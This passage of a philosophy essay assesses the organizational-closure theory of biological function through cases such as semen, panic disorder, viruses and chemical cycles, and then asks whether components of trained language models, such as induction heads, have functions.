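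The second clause also seems to admit too much. A mutation that makes a cell divide without limit produces more copies of itself in the same animal. Delancey's definition would apparently give the mutation the function of making cells divide, even while the tumor was killing the animal. Saborido and colleagues mention cancer as a difficulty for definitions that focus on a trait's own reproduction. This difficulty is a good reason to define functions as contributions to the whole system.

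Christensen and Bickhard had kept a single definition by treating a species as a self-maintaining system, which semen helps to maintain. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundaries or stable form, and that its own organization doesn't hold it together as an animal's does. Saborido and colleagues take this objection seriously. They think an ecosystem is a better candidate, since the loss of one species can lead to the loss of the rest, but they deny that semen gets its function from any such larger whole. A larger whole does seem right for the bee's sting, because a honeybee colony produces workers, and the workers feed, clean and defend it.

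### A system that outlives its members

Saborido and colleagues answered in 2011 that two stages belong to the same system if the earlier one passes its organization on to the later one through a continuous material connection. The account must already treat different stages of a body as one system, because bodies replace their materials, grow and age. If a body counted as a new system at every moment, one system would make the heart and a slightly later one would benefit from its pumping. Nothing would then maintain itself, and even hearts would have no functions.

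They argue that a parent and its offspring also meet this test. Part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring, which thereby acquires a self-maintaining organization. Parent and offspring together form a longer-lasting "encompassing system". Semen meets both conditions because the parent stage of this system makes it and it brings about the offspring stage. A body can survive only a few moments without its lungs but can go days without food. On this view, semen's contribution simply takes a generation to show.

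The test works better for eggs than for semen. A sperm contributes little besides DNA to the first cell of the offspring, while most of what keeps that cell alive comes from the egg. One could say that the mother's organization continues in the foal, and that semen is something this system needs but doesn't make, like oxygen.

The test also has no natural stopping point, because every living thing has an unbroken material connection to much earlier cells. Saborido and colleagues say that whether to consider one animal or several generations depends on what we want to explain. This is uncomfortably close to Cummins's theory, which lets an investigator's interests determine a part's function. They could answer that the investigator chooses only among systems that actually maintain themselves, a limit Cummins didn't set.

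Holt argues that the encompassing system cannot account for programmed cell death. Montévil and Mossio hold that a single cell has too little influence to be a constraint on the whole body, and that only large groups of cells can be one. A single molecule of caspase-3 would then have no function in the body, though biologists say it does. Holt also asks why the cell wall should work only for the cell if caspase-3 works for the animal.

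Perhaps the best reply is to count the body's whole supply of caspase-3 as one continuing part. Red blood cells last only about four months, but they keep alive the body that replaces them. Similarly, caspase-3 protects the body that keeps making it. Holt denies that this solves the problem, because a population of these molecules still works by destroying itself. But the whole supply is never destroyed all at once. The more serious problem is that the function then belongs to the supply and not to the molecule that did the work.

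### The argument of Artiga and Martínez

Mossio and colleagues had taken up Bickhard's charge of epiphenomenalism, objecting that selected-effects theories make what a part does now irrelevant to its function. In 2016 Artiga and Martínez argued that the encompassing system gives the closure account the same fault. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A part has a function only if it contributes to a system that maintains the part, at least partly because of such contributions.
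2. For semen, the only suitable system is a line of parents and offspring.
3. A particular donkey's semen affects only later generations, so its own effects can't explain why it exists.
4. It exists because earlier semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce.
5. The semen therefore has its function because of what earlier semen did.
6. A theory that bases functions on what earlier parts did for an animal's ancestors is historical, whether or not it mentions selection.
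7. The closure account is therefore historical where semen is concerned, and what this donkey's semen does is irrelevant to whether it has a function.

One could try to avoid the third step by treating the semen of all these generations as a single scattered object that maintains itself by fertilizing eggs. Artiga and Martínez call this way of counting parts "outlandish".

They then extend the argument to hearts. Donkeys' hearts have also kept the line of donkeys going, and the line has kept producing hearts. They see no principled reason why the line should determine the function of semen but not of hearts. This is the weakest part of their case, since a donkey's heart already meets the three conditions within the donkey, and it still meets them when it also helps to keep the line going.

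Artiga and Martínez argue that the closure account can't claim an advantage over selected-effects theories if it is epiphenomenalist too. They don't regard epiphenomenalism as a serious fault, and they accept that a badly formed kidney has a function it has never performed.

### A pattern or a sequence of events

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, organization and etiology*, reply that Artiga and Martínez have misunderstood closure. Their example is the heart and lungs, which depend on each other. The heart helps to maintain the lungs, which later help to maintain the heart, which later still helps to maintain the lungs again. Because time doesn't run backward, these events form a line. They form a circle only if we treat the earlier and later heart as the same and ignore when each contribution took place. Closure is therefore a pattern of dependence that leaves out the order of events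 in time.

Mossio and Saborido treat generations in the same way. A foal's heart and lungs depend on each other much as its father's did. Because these dependences recur, we can treat them as a single pattern that includes semen. Mossio and Saborido deny that this pattern is a lineage, which is a matter of who produced whom. They hold that a part has a function because of its place in the pattern, and that who produced whom is irrelevant.

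An observer needs time to discover such a pattern, but Mossio and Saborido deny that a part must have been at work for some time before it has a function. They allow that a part could perform its function only once in the history of life, and that present and future contributions can count. Wright said that a part "is there" because of what it does, which could be taken to mean that it *will* be there.

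This reply only partly succeeds. A diagram that leaves out time can show that semen and the organs that make it depend on each other, but a particular donkey's semen exists because of what earlier semen did. Mossio and Saborido can avoid appealing to ancestors by appealing to what the semen may do for a future foal. However, its function then doesn't explain why this semen is there, which is one of the two things their account was meant to explain.

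They also have to count a donkey's semen and its father's as the same functional part. They accept this but leave open whether the two are the same individual or only the same type. Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, had already argued that this distinction matters for malfunction, since the theory can count a stopped heart as malfunctioning only by appealing to its type. But a type does something only through its members, so one animal's heart would get its function from other hearts. If the function is what most members do, the theory wrongly implies that sperm don't have the function of fertilizing eggs, since hardly any do. If it is what past members did, the theory is historical.

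Mossio and Saborido respond by citing Saborido and Moreno, who look for the standard of malfunction in how an individual body regulates itself. That may work for a heart, but it is hard to apply to sperm, because a donkey's body doesn't register whether any of them reached an egg.

### Garson's two requirements

In 2018 Garson argued that nearly every theory of function relies on history somewhere. He requires a theory to distinguish functions from accidental benefits and to allow for malfunction. He admits that a theory that meets neither requirement could avoid history altogether, for example by calling every effect of a part its function. But he thinks the main theories that claim to do without history need it to meet his requirements.

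One of Garson's targets is the propensity theory, proposed by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter in 1987, which holds that a part's function is what it tends to do for an animal's survival and reproduction in its natural habitat. Garson suspects that a natural habitat is simply the environment in which a species has recently done well, which would make function depend on the past even though a tendency seems to be a fact about the present. For example, if the Arctic ice melted suddenly, we would go on calling it the polar bear's natural habitat for some time.

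He finds history in Boorse's later work too. Boorse counts as disease whatever reduces a part's performance below what is typical for the species. To allow for a disease that affects everyone, he measures what is typical over a period that may include millennia. Boorse could answer that even if his notion of disease depends on history, his notion of function need not, because he defines a function simply as a contribution to a goal and uses what is typical only to say which functioning is *normal*.

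Some philosophers have suggested that a part malfunctions when it doesn't do what people want. Garson replies that he would like his hands to have retractable claws, but they aren't malfunctioning without them. He recognizes one truly ahistorical theory that tries to meet his requirements, Bence Nanay's, which bases a part's function on what it does in possible situations close to the actual one. But this theory seems to imply that lactose intolerance is a malfunction in most Pacific Islanders, and biologists don't consider it one.

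The closure account escapes Garson's conclusion partly by failing his first requirement, since it counts holding up glasses as a secondary function of the nose. Artiga sees no way to decide which functions belong to a more basic way of staying alive without asking which way evolved first, and that would bring history back into the account. One could instead count the constraints involved, but counting them in a human body would be very difficult.

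### Selection, ancestors and the past

Calling a theory of function non-historical might mean that functions don't require selection, that they don't require ancestors, or that they don't require any past at all. Even if Artiga and Martínez are right about everything else, the closure account doesn't require selection. Suppose that all donkeys had always had the same kind of semen, so there were never any variants for selection to act on. The semen would still have helped donkeys to reproduce, and on their reading of the account that is enough to give it a function.

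If functions have to explain why parts are present, they still require a past, though possibly a very short one. When Bickhard's accidental lion first comes into existence, its heart hasn't pumped anything yet. The lion will soon die if the heart doesn't pump, which may be enough to give the heart a function, but that function can't explain why the heart is there. A few minutes later it can, because the lion would have died without those minutes of pumping.

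Artiga doubts that such explanations account for much, even in ordinary animals. A person's heart does far more to maintain their ears than the ears do, and a deaf person's body maintains its ears just as well as anyone else's. His point works for ears but not for hearts, since a body can't maintain a heart for long unless something pumps its blood. Selected-effects theorists have a better explanation of ears, which is that people are born with them partly because hearing helped their ancestors survive.

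A lion's heart has a function regardless of the lion's ancestry, because the lion's other organs need it to pump. Reproductive parts can also have functions without ancestors, if future contributions count. If a new mutation adds a chemical to a beetle's semen that protects eggs from mold, then on Mossio and Saborido's account the chemical can have that function immediately. But if another beetle with the mutation made a defective version, the defect would not affect the rest of its body. Calling the chemical defective would require comparing it with what other beetles make or what earlier beetles made.

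## The objection that too many systems qualify, 2017 to 2026

The closure account has trouble explaining why semen and bee stings have functions, though they plainly do. In his 2017 paper, Garson raises the opposite objection, that the closure account, like other self-maintenance theories, attributes functions to things that have none. Philosophers call this the liberality objection.

Selected-effects theorists exclude cases like Boorse's leaking hose by requiring selection. Self-maintenance theorists keep the idea that a part helps itself persist and add a further condition, so Garson calls their theories "persistence-plus." Schlosser adds complexity, Mossio and colleagues add differentiation, and McLaughlin adds benefit. Garson argues that panic disorder is both complex and differentiated, and that a naturalistic theory can't appeal to benefit. He thinks it makes no difference whether a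 theorist counts past contributions, future ones or a pattern outside time.

### How panic disorder sustains itself

People with panic disorder have repeated attacks of sudden, intense fear. Garson relies on an explanation of these attacks that the psychologist David Clark developed in the 1980s. Suppose a woman feels light-headed in a yoga pose and thinks she is having a heart attack. She becomes frightened, pays close attention to her body and notices more sensations, which frighten her further, until she has a panic attack.

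That attack makes others more likely. Because she worries about having another, she watches for odd sensations and finds them. She also stops doing yoga, so she never learns that the pose is harmless. Some researchers think difficulty tolerating uncertainty also helps keep the disorder going.

Schlosser requires that a system be able to bring about its own recurrence in different ways as circumstances vary. Garson illustrates this with the mimic octopus, which can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake. The hose can only leak gas, so it fails this requirement. A moth's camouflage also does only one thing, but Garson suggests that Schlosser could count everything the moth goes on to do because its camouflage saved it from being eaten.

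Panic disorder seems to pass this test, since vigilance and avoidance lead to the next attack in different ways. Which of them does so plausibly also depends on circumstances. If a friend persuades the woman to go back to her class, she can no longer avoid the pose, but her vigilance may still bring on an attack.

The disorder also seems differentiated. The belief that the pose causes heart attacks leads to avoidance, vigilance leads to more misreadings of harmless sensations, and the attacks strengthen both the belief and the vigilance. Garson describes these parts in psychological terms but assumes that a brain mechanism underlies each one. Yet it would be strange to say that panic attacks have the function of making people vigilant. Researchers almost always describe panic disorder as involving a *dysfunction*.

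McLaughlin can exclude panic attacks because they don't benefit the person who has them. Garson objects that McLaughlin never properly explains what it means for a system to have a good. McLaughlin takes the idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who imagined clay crystals that copy themselves at different rates and pass on their features. Bedau denied that the crystals have functions, because nothing is good or bad for a crystal. Garson suspects that any careful account of what is good for a system would go beyond a naturalistic theory, which many philosophers think should use only value-neutral terms.

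McLaughlin could define a system's good as its survival, which is value-neutral. But vigilance also helps the panic disorder survive. McLaughlin would need a reason to say that the woman has a good and her disorder doesn't, and the closure account faces a similar problem.

### Does the panic system make its own parts?

The first of the closure account's three conditions is that a part must help maintain the organization of a system. The woman's vigilance helps maintain her disorder but does nothing to keep her alive, so it meets this condition if the system is the disorder, but not if it is the woman.

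The next condition is that this organization produce and maintain the part. The attacks that the disorder triggers are events, not parts. The woman's heart, nerve cells and adrenal glands are parts, but her body would have made them even if she had never had an attack. The best candidates are the false belief and the habit of vigilance. She had neither before, and each attack strengthens both, so the disorder seems to produce them.

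It's less clear that the disorder *maintains* the belief. By staying away from yoga, she avoids evidence that would correct it, much as the gas keeps the scientist from mending the hose. But protecting something from interference isn't the same as maintaining it. The connections between nerve cells that store her belief also need energy and repair, which the rest of her body supplies.

The belief and the vigilance contribute in different ways, so they meet the last condition, differentiation. Garson therefore has a reasonable case under the 2009 wording, provided that the disorder can count as a system.

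In *Biological Organization* (2024), Bich answers with the stricter notion of closure. He says panic disorder is only a behavior that reinforces itself. One process leads to another and eventually back to the first, but the constraints that generate these processes lie outside the cycle. In *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, Rider makes the same point with an example from Mossio and Moreno. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could keep striking one another forever, but their collisions would never make or repair a ball.

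This is right about the nerve cells, but the belief isn't so clearly outside the cycle. It affects how the woman interprets a sensation and is still there afterward, so it seems to be a constraint by Montévil and Mossio's definition. The belief and the vigilance also sustain each other, but they can't make the brain they depend on. Bich requires that we can trace how every component is produced within the system, and for the belief, we can do that only if the system includes the woman's whole body.

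### Counting only what helps the whole

If the system is the woman's body, her vigilance has no function, because it doesn't help maintain that body. Garson accepts that this reply would deal with panic disorder, but he thinks it goes against the purpose of the theory, which was meant to cover any suitably organized system, not only organisms. Saborido and colleagues, for example, suggest that parts of ecosystems can have functions.

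However, a closure theorist can make this reply without mentioning organisms, by saying that a part has a function only if it helps maintain the largest closed system that produces it. An ecosystem might be such a system even though a panic disorder isn't. Awkwardly, though, if a forest is a closed system, the slowness of its mice might have the function of feeding owls.

The reply also has a problem with luck, because Mossio and colleagues don't require a part's contributions to be frequent. If the woman goes to the hospital because of a panic attack and a doctor happens to find a treatable cancer, the attack has helped to keep her alive. On their account, it could then have a secondary function, as the heart's noise does. To exclude panic attacks completely, they would have to exclude lucky contributions too.

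### Tumors and viruses

Garson raises another objection to his own argument, which is that vigilance could have a function for the panic disorder. Parts of viruses can have functions even though they harm the host, and he thinks the same is true of tumors. For example, a mechanism that helps a tumor resist treatment has a function for the tumor, but not for the patient.

Garson answers that it could, but that persistence is the wrong kind of evidence. Tumor cells vary, and some survive and multiply better than others. Populations of them have evolved ways to avoid programmed death and escape the immune system. During immunotherapy, some tumors change which proteins they make and become more resistant. If panic disorder produced new variants that resisted new therapies, Garson would be inclined to say that its parts had functions. So he hasn't found a difference between tumors and panic disorder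 that a skeptic of the selected-effects theory would have to accept as the relevant one.

Self-maintenance theorists can also give functions to the parts of tumor cells, because each cell is alive and maintains itself. Bickhard had already said that something can be functional for a parasite and dysfunctional for its host. Viruses are harder to account for, because a virus does nothing to maintain itself outside a cell, and inside one, the host's ribosomes build its proteins. Yet the virus's protein coat protects its genes on the way to the next cell, which looks like a function. Selected-effects theorists can easily explain this function, but the closure account seems too narrow to include it unless it treats the whole line of viruses and the cells they infect as one system.

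### Requiring regulation

Bich argues that closure leaves out something that every organism has to do. A cell can't run all its processes at once, and some of them interfere with others. Certain bacteria, for example, release oxygen in photosynthesis, but oxygen poisons the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen. They use light during the day and capture nitrogen at night. To manage this, a cell needs parts that control other parts, and Bich sets four requirements for such control:

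1. The controlling part acts on other constraints, not directly on the basic processes.
2. The system itself makes the controlling part.
3. The controlling part is sensitive to changes and acts differently depending on what it senses.
4. By acting in this way, it helps maintain the system.

The control of tryptophan production in bacteria meets all four. When tryptophan is plentiful, two molecules of it activate a repressor protein, which attaches to the DNA and blocks the genes for five enzymes that help make tryptophan. When tryptophan runs out, the repressor no longer blocks the genes, and the cell can make the enzymes again.

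Neither a flame nor a candle with its cup of melted wax has anything like the repressor. But panic disorder involves a lot of regulation. The woman's brain, which her body produced, detects what it treats as signs of danger and changes what her heart and adrenal glands do. Only the last requirement excludes her false alarms, because they don't help keep her alive. Requiring regulation therefore adds nothing against panic disorder, since requiring a contribution to the whole already excluded it. Bich claims that a closed system can't remain viable without regulation, but he doesn't list regulation among his conditions for having a function.

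Rider uses regulation to explain what has gone wrong in panic disorder. If the woman's nervous system detects danger where there is none, the system that regulates her heart and glands is itself dysfunctional. This fits what clinicians say better than denying that panic has a function. But Rider relies on Moreno and Mossio's account of malfunction, which, as Barandiaran objects, leaves out faults in regulation itself. The woman has this kind of fault, because her heart responds correctly to the signals it receives and the fault is in the nervous system that sends them.

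González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, argue that selected-effects theorists should count regulation as a kind of selection. A gardener who keeps the flowers and pulls up the weeds is selecting flowers, whether or not the flowers reproduce. Similarly, a regulatory mechanism lets some of an organism's activities continue and stops others. On their view, an activity has the purpose of producing some result if such a mechanism promotes the activity because it tends to produce that result. The purpose of a bacterium's swimming is to reach sugar because its control system interrupts the swimming when the bacterium heads toward less sugar. If its sensors responded to a useless chemical instead, the purpose of its swimming would be to reach that chemical.

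This suggests a plausible account of panic disorder. Staying away from yoga relieves the woman's fear, and the relief strengthens her habit of avoiding it. If whatever strengthens the habit counts as a regulatory mechanism, the purpose of her avoidance is to reduce fear. Its purpose is not to cause more attacks, because that isn't why her brain promotes it.

González de Prado and Saborido acknowledge that, on their account, a regulatory mechanism has a purpose only if another mechanism regulates it. The mechanism at the top of a hierarchy would therefore have no purpose, at least from this source. They also require that the mechanism belong to a self-maintaining system. This excludes a thermostat, since a house doesn't build or repair its thermostat. But it's hard to see why selection should need such a system, since a gardener can select flowers without being part of the garden.

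### A three-step chemical cycle

Panic disorder occurs only in living bodies, so a closure theorist can say that the body is the system that matters. The theorist can't give that answer for chemical cycles outside organisms. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, describes a cycle in which molecule A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A.

García-Valdecasas uses this example against Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis. The cycle has everything they required of a self-producing system except a physical boundary of its own, and they excluded such cycles for that reason. But they also held that a living thing is defined by its organization, not its materials, so he thinks the exclusion may be arbitrary. He denies that the cycle has any purpose. It produces new molecules of A, B and C, but there is no individual that benefits.

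He criticizes the closure account for never identifying who benefits from closure and for treating mutual dependence as enough to unite a set of constraints into an individual. But his cycle is also a problem for that account. Each molecule speeds up a reaction without being changed by it, so it is a constraint. If the molecules break down over time, each kind depends directly on another kind for its replacement. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, the three kinds then seem to form a closed set. Mossio and colleagues denied functions to molecules that all do the same thing, but here each kind helps make something different.

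Requiring regulation would exclude this cycle, because nothing in it senses conditions and adjusts the reactions. But it would also exclude the set of molecules with a membrane, to which Mossio and colleagues did attribute functions.

García-Valdecasas prefers a theory of Deacon's, whose model of the simplest purposive system, the autogen, is surprisingly similar. In an autogen, a cycle of reactions makes a by-product that forms a shell. The shell encloses the molecules and stops the reactions before they use up their raw materials. If it breaks where more raw materials are available, the reactions start again and a new shell forms. García-Valdecasas holds that the whole benefits because the two processes keep each other from running to exhaustion. But the benefit still seems to be that the whole lasts longer. He disagrees with Mossio and colleagues about what makes a system purposive, yet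 they place the first purposes at nearly the same point in chemistry.

### A definition or a model

Rider expects every new condition to lead to new counterexamples, and proposes that we stop treating closure as a definition. Levins, the biologist who discussed the fruit flies, argued in 1966 that a model can't be as general, realistic and precise as possible all at once. Rider regards closure as a very general model, so it will fit some cases nobody had in mind. Rider thinks we should judge it by whether it helps biologists build more specific models and design experiments. In one of Rider's examples, researchers grow breast cells in a three-dimensional culture and vary the constraints on them to learn how the tissue takes shape.

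This is a good defense of closure as a research tool, but it doesn't help much with functions. Mossio and colleagues wanted to explain what makes it true that hearts are for pumping, regardless of what an investigator wants to know. If hearts had functions only within a useful model, their functions would depend on the modeler's interests, much as they do for Cummins. Rider also admits that closure theorists don't agree on whether they are building models, and quotes a passage in which Mossio and Bich contrast their approach with modeling.

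Garson had anticipated the complaint that definitions and counterexamples are an outdated way to do philosophy. He replies that self-maintenance theorists use the same method when they assume that flames, hurricanes and leaking hoses have no functions. He adds that panic disorder, unlike Swampman, really exists, and that he bases his verdict about it on how psychologists and biologists talk.

The charge of a double standard is fair, but the appeal to professional usage is weaker, because psychiatrists could be wrong about what counts as a dysfunction. Garson himself stresses in *Madness as strategy* (2024) that the current medical framework is historically contingent and fragile. Ecologists disagree about functions even more than psychiatrists do. *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function* (2025) objects to ranking theories of function in ecology by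 which cases they include and exclude.

### Rocks on a beach

Garson's own theory also faces the objection that too many systems qualify. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), he defends a looser notion of selection, which requires only that some members of a population outlast others because of what they do, as happens among connections in a developing brain. The philosopher Justine Kingsbury had already pointed out in 2008 that waves wear away soft rocks on a beach faster than hard ones. The hard rocks last longer because they resist the waves, so under this notion their hardness would seem to have the function of resisting waves.

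Garson answers that the rocks aren't a population in the relevant sense. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The survival of one connection between nerve cells may make another's less likely, but a soft rock would presumably wear away just as fast if the hard ones weren't there.

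On real beaches, rocks grind against one another in the surf, and a boulder can shelter the pebbles behind it. Because these rocks affect one another's chances of lasting, the definition may not exclude them. González de Prado and Saborido also doubt that selection requires interaction. An examiner can select a candidate for an award even if only one person applies. They exclude the rocks because no mechanism selects among them, but natural selection usually has no such mechanism either.

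Competition between species raises a different problem. Suppose a tall plant crowds out a shorter species by taking its light. The two species affect each other's chances of survival, so the tall plant's height could acquire a function from this contest alone. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring the competitors to be of a similar type. Dussault (2026) replies in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* that this requirement is arbitrary on one reading and, on a more principled reading, still lets competition between species create functions.

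Garson's theory may not support his own verdict on panic disorder. If the connections that store the woman's fear of yoga were selected over others in her brain, they would have a function on his theory. González de Prado and Saborido cite a related criticism by Fagerberg, who argued in 2022 that the theory implies some traits are both functional and dysfunctional. They accept this result because different kinds of selection can give a trait conflicting purposes. If they are right, Garson can hardly fault the closure account just for finding functions in a disorder.

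García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, object that selected-effects theories, including Garson's, leave out benefit to the organism. They think a trait's benefit usually explains why selection kept it, so the benefit should determine the function. Dussault proposes limiting Garson's theory to "selection for service." If this means that items must last because of what they do for something larger, it excludes the rocks, which do nothing for the beach, but still includes connections that last because they help the brain work. Garson's theory would then need an account of what it means to serve a brain, and the closure account was an attempt to explain what it means for a part to serve a whole.

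## Whether the parts of a trained network have functions, 2022 to 2026

Mossio and colleagues left open whether training gives functions to the parts of a network. They expected their account to cover artifacts, but they deferred these to later work and didn't mention neural networks. We therefore have to infer how their three conditions apply to a network, and the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the system.

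### A part that copies names

A language model is a trained network that predicts the next word of a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word) by giving each possibility a probability. Many language models contain a part called an induction head. Suppose a story mentions "Professor Okonkwo", and the word "Professor" appears again a page later. The head finds the earlier "Professor", picks up the word that followed it, and makes "Okonkwo" more probable. It relies on another head, earlier in the network, that adds to each word a record of the word before it.

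Both heads consist of weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. The weights start out random, and nobody chooses them one by one. During training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous number of texts. A program measures the error in each prediction, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts all the weights a little to reduce it. The induction head develops because copying what came before improves the predictions.

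### Kept for its effects

The head seems to fit Wright's formula. It is there because it copies, and the copying results from its being there. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, concludes that parts formed in this way have functions. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training preserves the weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda". Those weights then have the function of producing that answer, and they can fail to do so.

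Butlin knows that Boorse's leaking hose also fits the formula. He leaves the formula as it is and follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who lists natural selection and learning from feedback as separate ways for a feature to gain a function. Butlin argues that learning, unlike a leak, can build up complex adaptations bit by bit and enables a system to bring about results reliably. He adds that every actual learning process has functions of its own, given by either natural selection or a designer. This last point weakens the parallel with hearts, because if engineers gave the training program its function, the head may owe its function partly to them.

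Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection isn't perfect. He doesn't mention that the training program calculates which small change would reduce the error and makes it, rather than trying out several versions of a head and keeping the best. Garson's looser notion of selection requires some items to outlast others, and it isn't obvious that anything in training does. The head's effects still explain why its weights ended up as they did, so a theorist who cares mainly about Wright's "because" can ignore this difference.

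Something can have a function without having goals; a heart, for example, isn't trying to do anything. According to Butlin, a system has goals only if it learned to produce outputs for the sake of what they make possible later. His example is a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, meaning that it received a score rather than the right answer. It could learn a move that earned nothing at once but led to more points later. In a language model trained only to predict the next word, the parts have functions, but the model has no goals, because its guesses in training never affect what it reads next. Developers now routinely follow this training with reinforcement learning on tasks that have many steps, so many current models would probably have goals by Butlin's test.

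### The three conditions during training

The first condition is that the part help maintain the organization of a system. Weights need maintaining during training, even though they are stored numbers, because many training programs shrink every weight slightly at every step, a technique called weight decay. At a realistic rate of 0.003 percent per step, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to about 5 percent of its starting value after 100,000 steps. A weight stays large only if the program keeps restoring it, which the program does only while the weight helps reduce the error.

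The two heads also help to maintain each other. The program uses the earlier head's output to calculate how to adjust the induction head, and it calculates the earlier head's adjustment by working back through the induction head. If either head stopped working, the program would do much less to restore the other.

The second condition is weaker than it sounds. As Mossio and colleagues word it, the system has to produce and maintain the part "under some constraints" that its organization exerts, and the rest of the network does constrain how the program adjusts the head. The third condition, differentiation, is also easy to meet, because different heads do different things. By Montévil and Mossio's later definition, the two heads might form a small closed set, since each shapes the process that restores the other and stays unchanged during any one calculation.

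Closure theorists would surely resist this conclusion, with good reason. Their account is about systems that help maintain the flow of energy and matter they depend on, as a flame does by drawing in air. The network does nothing to keep the electricity flowing, and the training program, which does both the shrinking and the restoring, would run without the network. The case resembles Christensen and Bickhard's howling loudspeaker, which sustains its own sound on an amplifier's power.

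If the system also includes the program and the computer, it does produce the head, but the head now fails the first condition because it does nothing for the program or the computer. The program will run for its scheduled number of steps whether or not the head learns to copy a name.

### On a disk

When training ends, the engineers save the weights in a file, and the resemblance to a flame disappears. Nothing shrinks or restores the weights any more. Storage devices slowly lose data, so data centers keep spare copies, but the network takes no part in that work. Even when someone runs the model, the head can copy names billions of times without changing its weights, so the copying no longer does anything inside the network to keep the head in existence.

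Inactivity can't be the whole reason for denying that the parts of a switched-off model have functions. A frozen embryo is inactive too, and it would be odd to say that its parts lose their functions in the freezer. But the embryo resumes maintaining itself once thawed, unlike a model, which does nothing but predict words when someone switches it back on.

Butlin argues that a network trained by reinforcement is still an agent after engineers have frozen its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. By the same reasoning, the induction head would keep its function. This reasoning also suits the way companies run many copies of one model file. Each copy of the head comes from an earlier head that copied names, and it exists partly because the earlier one did so. Millikan's main definition, which requires copying, therefore fits the copies better than the original.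 Butlin doesn't make this point, but it gives selected-effects theorists a way to include trained networks without relaxing their idea of selection very much.

### Purposes from outside

Several writers in the self-maintenance tradition have reached negative conclusions about AI, mostly about its agency. Applying these conclusions to the parts of a network requires a further step.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the fact that organisms make themselves. A cell produces its own enzymes and membrane, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on living. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and computing environment from someone else. Jaeger also points out that engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, whereas in a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are themselves products of that reading.

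But Jaeger also writes that algorithms "can have purposes", which an outside agent imposes on them, and that we can generally assign particular functions to particular parts of a machine. A lawn mower's blade is for cutting grass because people want short grass. By the same reasoning, the induction head could be for copying names, as long as the purpose is ours and not the model's.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, test language models against an earlier definition of agency with three requirements. An agent must produce or at least sustain itself as a distinct individual. Its own conditions of survival must make some things good and others bad for it, as sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad. And it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They find that a language model fails the first two requirements. They have trouble saying what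 the individual would be, since the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing. They also find that nothing is at stake for the model, and that its standard of success in training is a measure of error that engineers chose. The model partly meets the third requirement when it can feed its own output back in and use tools.

The point about the error measure is weaker than it looks, because animals didn't choose what selection would favor either, and Butlin could say that training has built the engineers' standard into the weights. A better argument for Barandiaran and Almendros is that the network does so little to keep itself going. They call what a model does "operations", sequences of events that people can interpret as steps toward some end. Like Jaeger, they allow for functions that come from outside.

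Newer systems keep notes between conversations, use tools and respond to the results, which makes them look more circular. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, take these features seriously but call them "engineered approximations of closure". Information circulates, but these loops don't rebuild the servers, programs or objectives they depend on. Rubin, Roli and colleagues acknowledge that living things can be simulated in some respects. They don't discuss the parts of a network, but if having a function requires closure, their argument implies that such loops don't give the induction head a function.

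### What the models can do

Jaeger's paper also contains forecasts that do not follow from his account of life. He thought it extremely unlikely that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. He also wrote that algorithms would never surpass people in general intelligence and that no language model would ever set its own goals.

These claims are hard to test as he states them, because he makes setting one's own goals part of the definition of general intelligence. A machine could do everything a person can do at a desk and still not count as generally intelligent. Some of his narrower claims are testable, and later evidence counts against them. He held that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity or common sense, and that a purely formal system can't accommodate double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros, who share his view of agency, report that language models can explain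 jokes and have passed common-sense tests designed to be hard for them.

Barandiaran and Almendros's remarks about performance are also out of date. They wrote that language models were still far behind people on tests of long, many-step tasks, where small mistakes can pile up. Mazeika and colleagues introduced one such test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. It gives AI systems real freelance projects, and at first the best system matched or beat a human professional on only 2.5 percent of them. Later systems have done much better. Barandiaran and Almendros also used as evidence their claim that ChatGPT never notices a mistake unless someone asks, but current models often stop partway through a problem and correct themselves.

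They rightly called performance an open question and didn't rest their case on it. They accept that a model with the right extensions may already be an autonomous agent, if that only means something that completes a series of tasks by itself. A model can do a freelancer's job without making or repairing any part of itself, while a bacterium makes and repairs its own parts even if all it does is swim toward sugar. Self-maintenance theorists have no reason to expect such a model to be stupid, and they should avoid claiming that it is.

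### The company that keeps it running

Stored weights don't maintain themselves, but a company that sells access to a language model maintains them by paying for electricity, replacing broken machines and preserving the file. Customers pay the company because the model answers well, which it does partly because the induction head copies names correctly. If the answers became bad enough, customers would leave and the company might retire the model. In this wider system, unlike in training, the head's copying therefore helps keep the model running.

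Mossio and colleagues allowed for something like this with their secondary functions, such as the nose's holding up eyeglasses. Some of these functions depend on what they call "socio-technical interactions". They don't apply the idea to machines, but their conditions seem to carry over. The company made the attention head and preserves it, and the head helps to maintain the company. Other parts of the company, such as a billing system and a repair team, help to maintain it in other ways. If a company is the right kind of system, the head has a function in it.

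It is far from certain that a company qualifies. Christensen and Bickhard would probably accept one, since they counted cities as autonomous systems. Montévil and Mossio's stricter definition excludes even the group of hunters and cooks, because they help one another too indirectly. A company keeps its engineers alive even more indirectly, by paying them.

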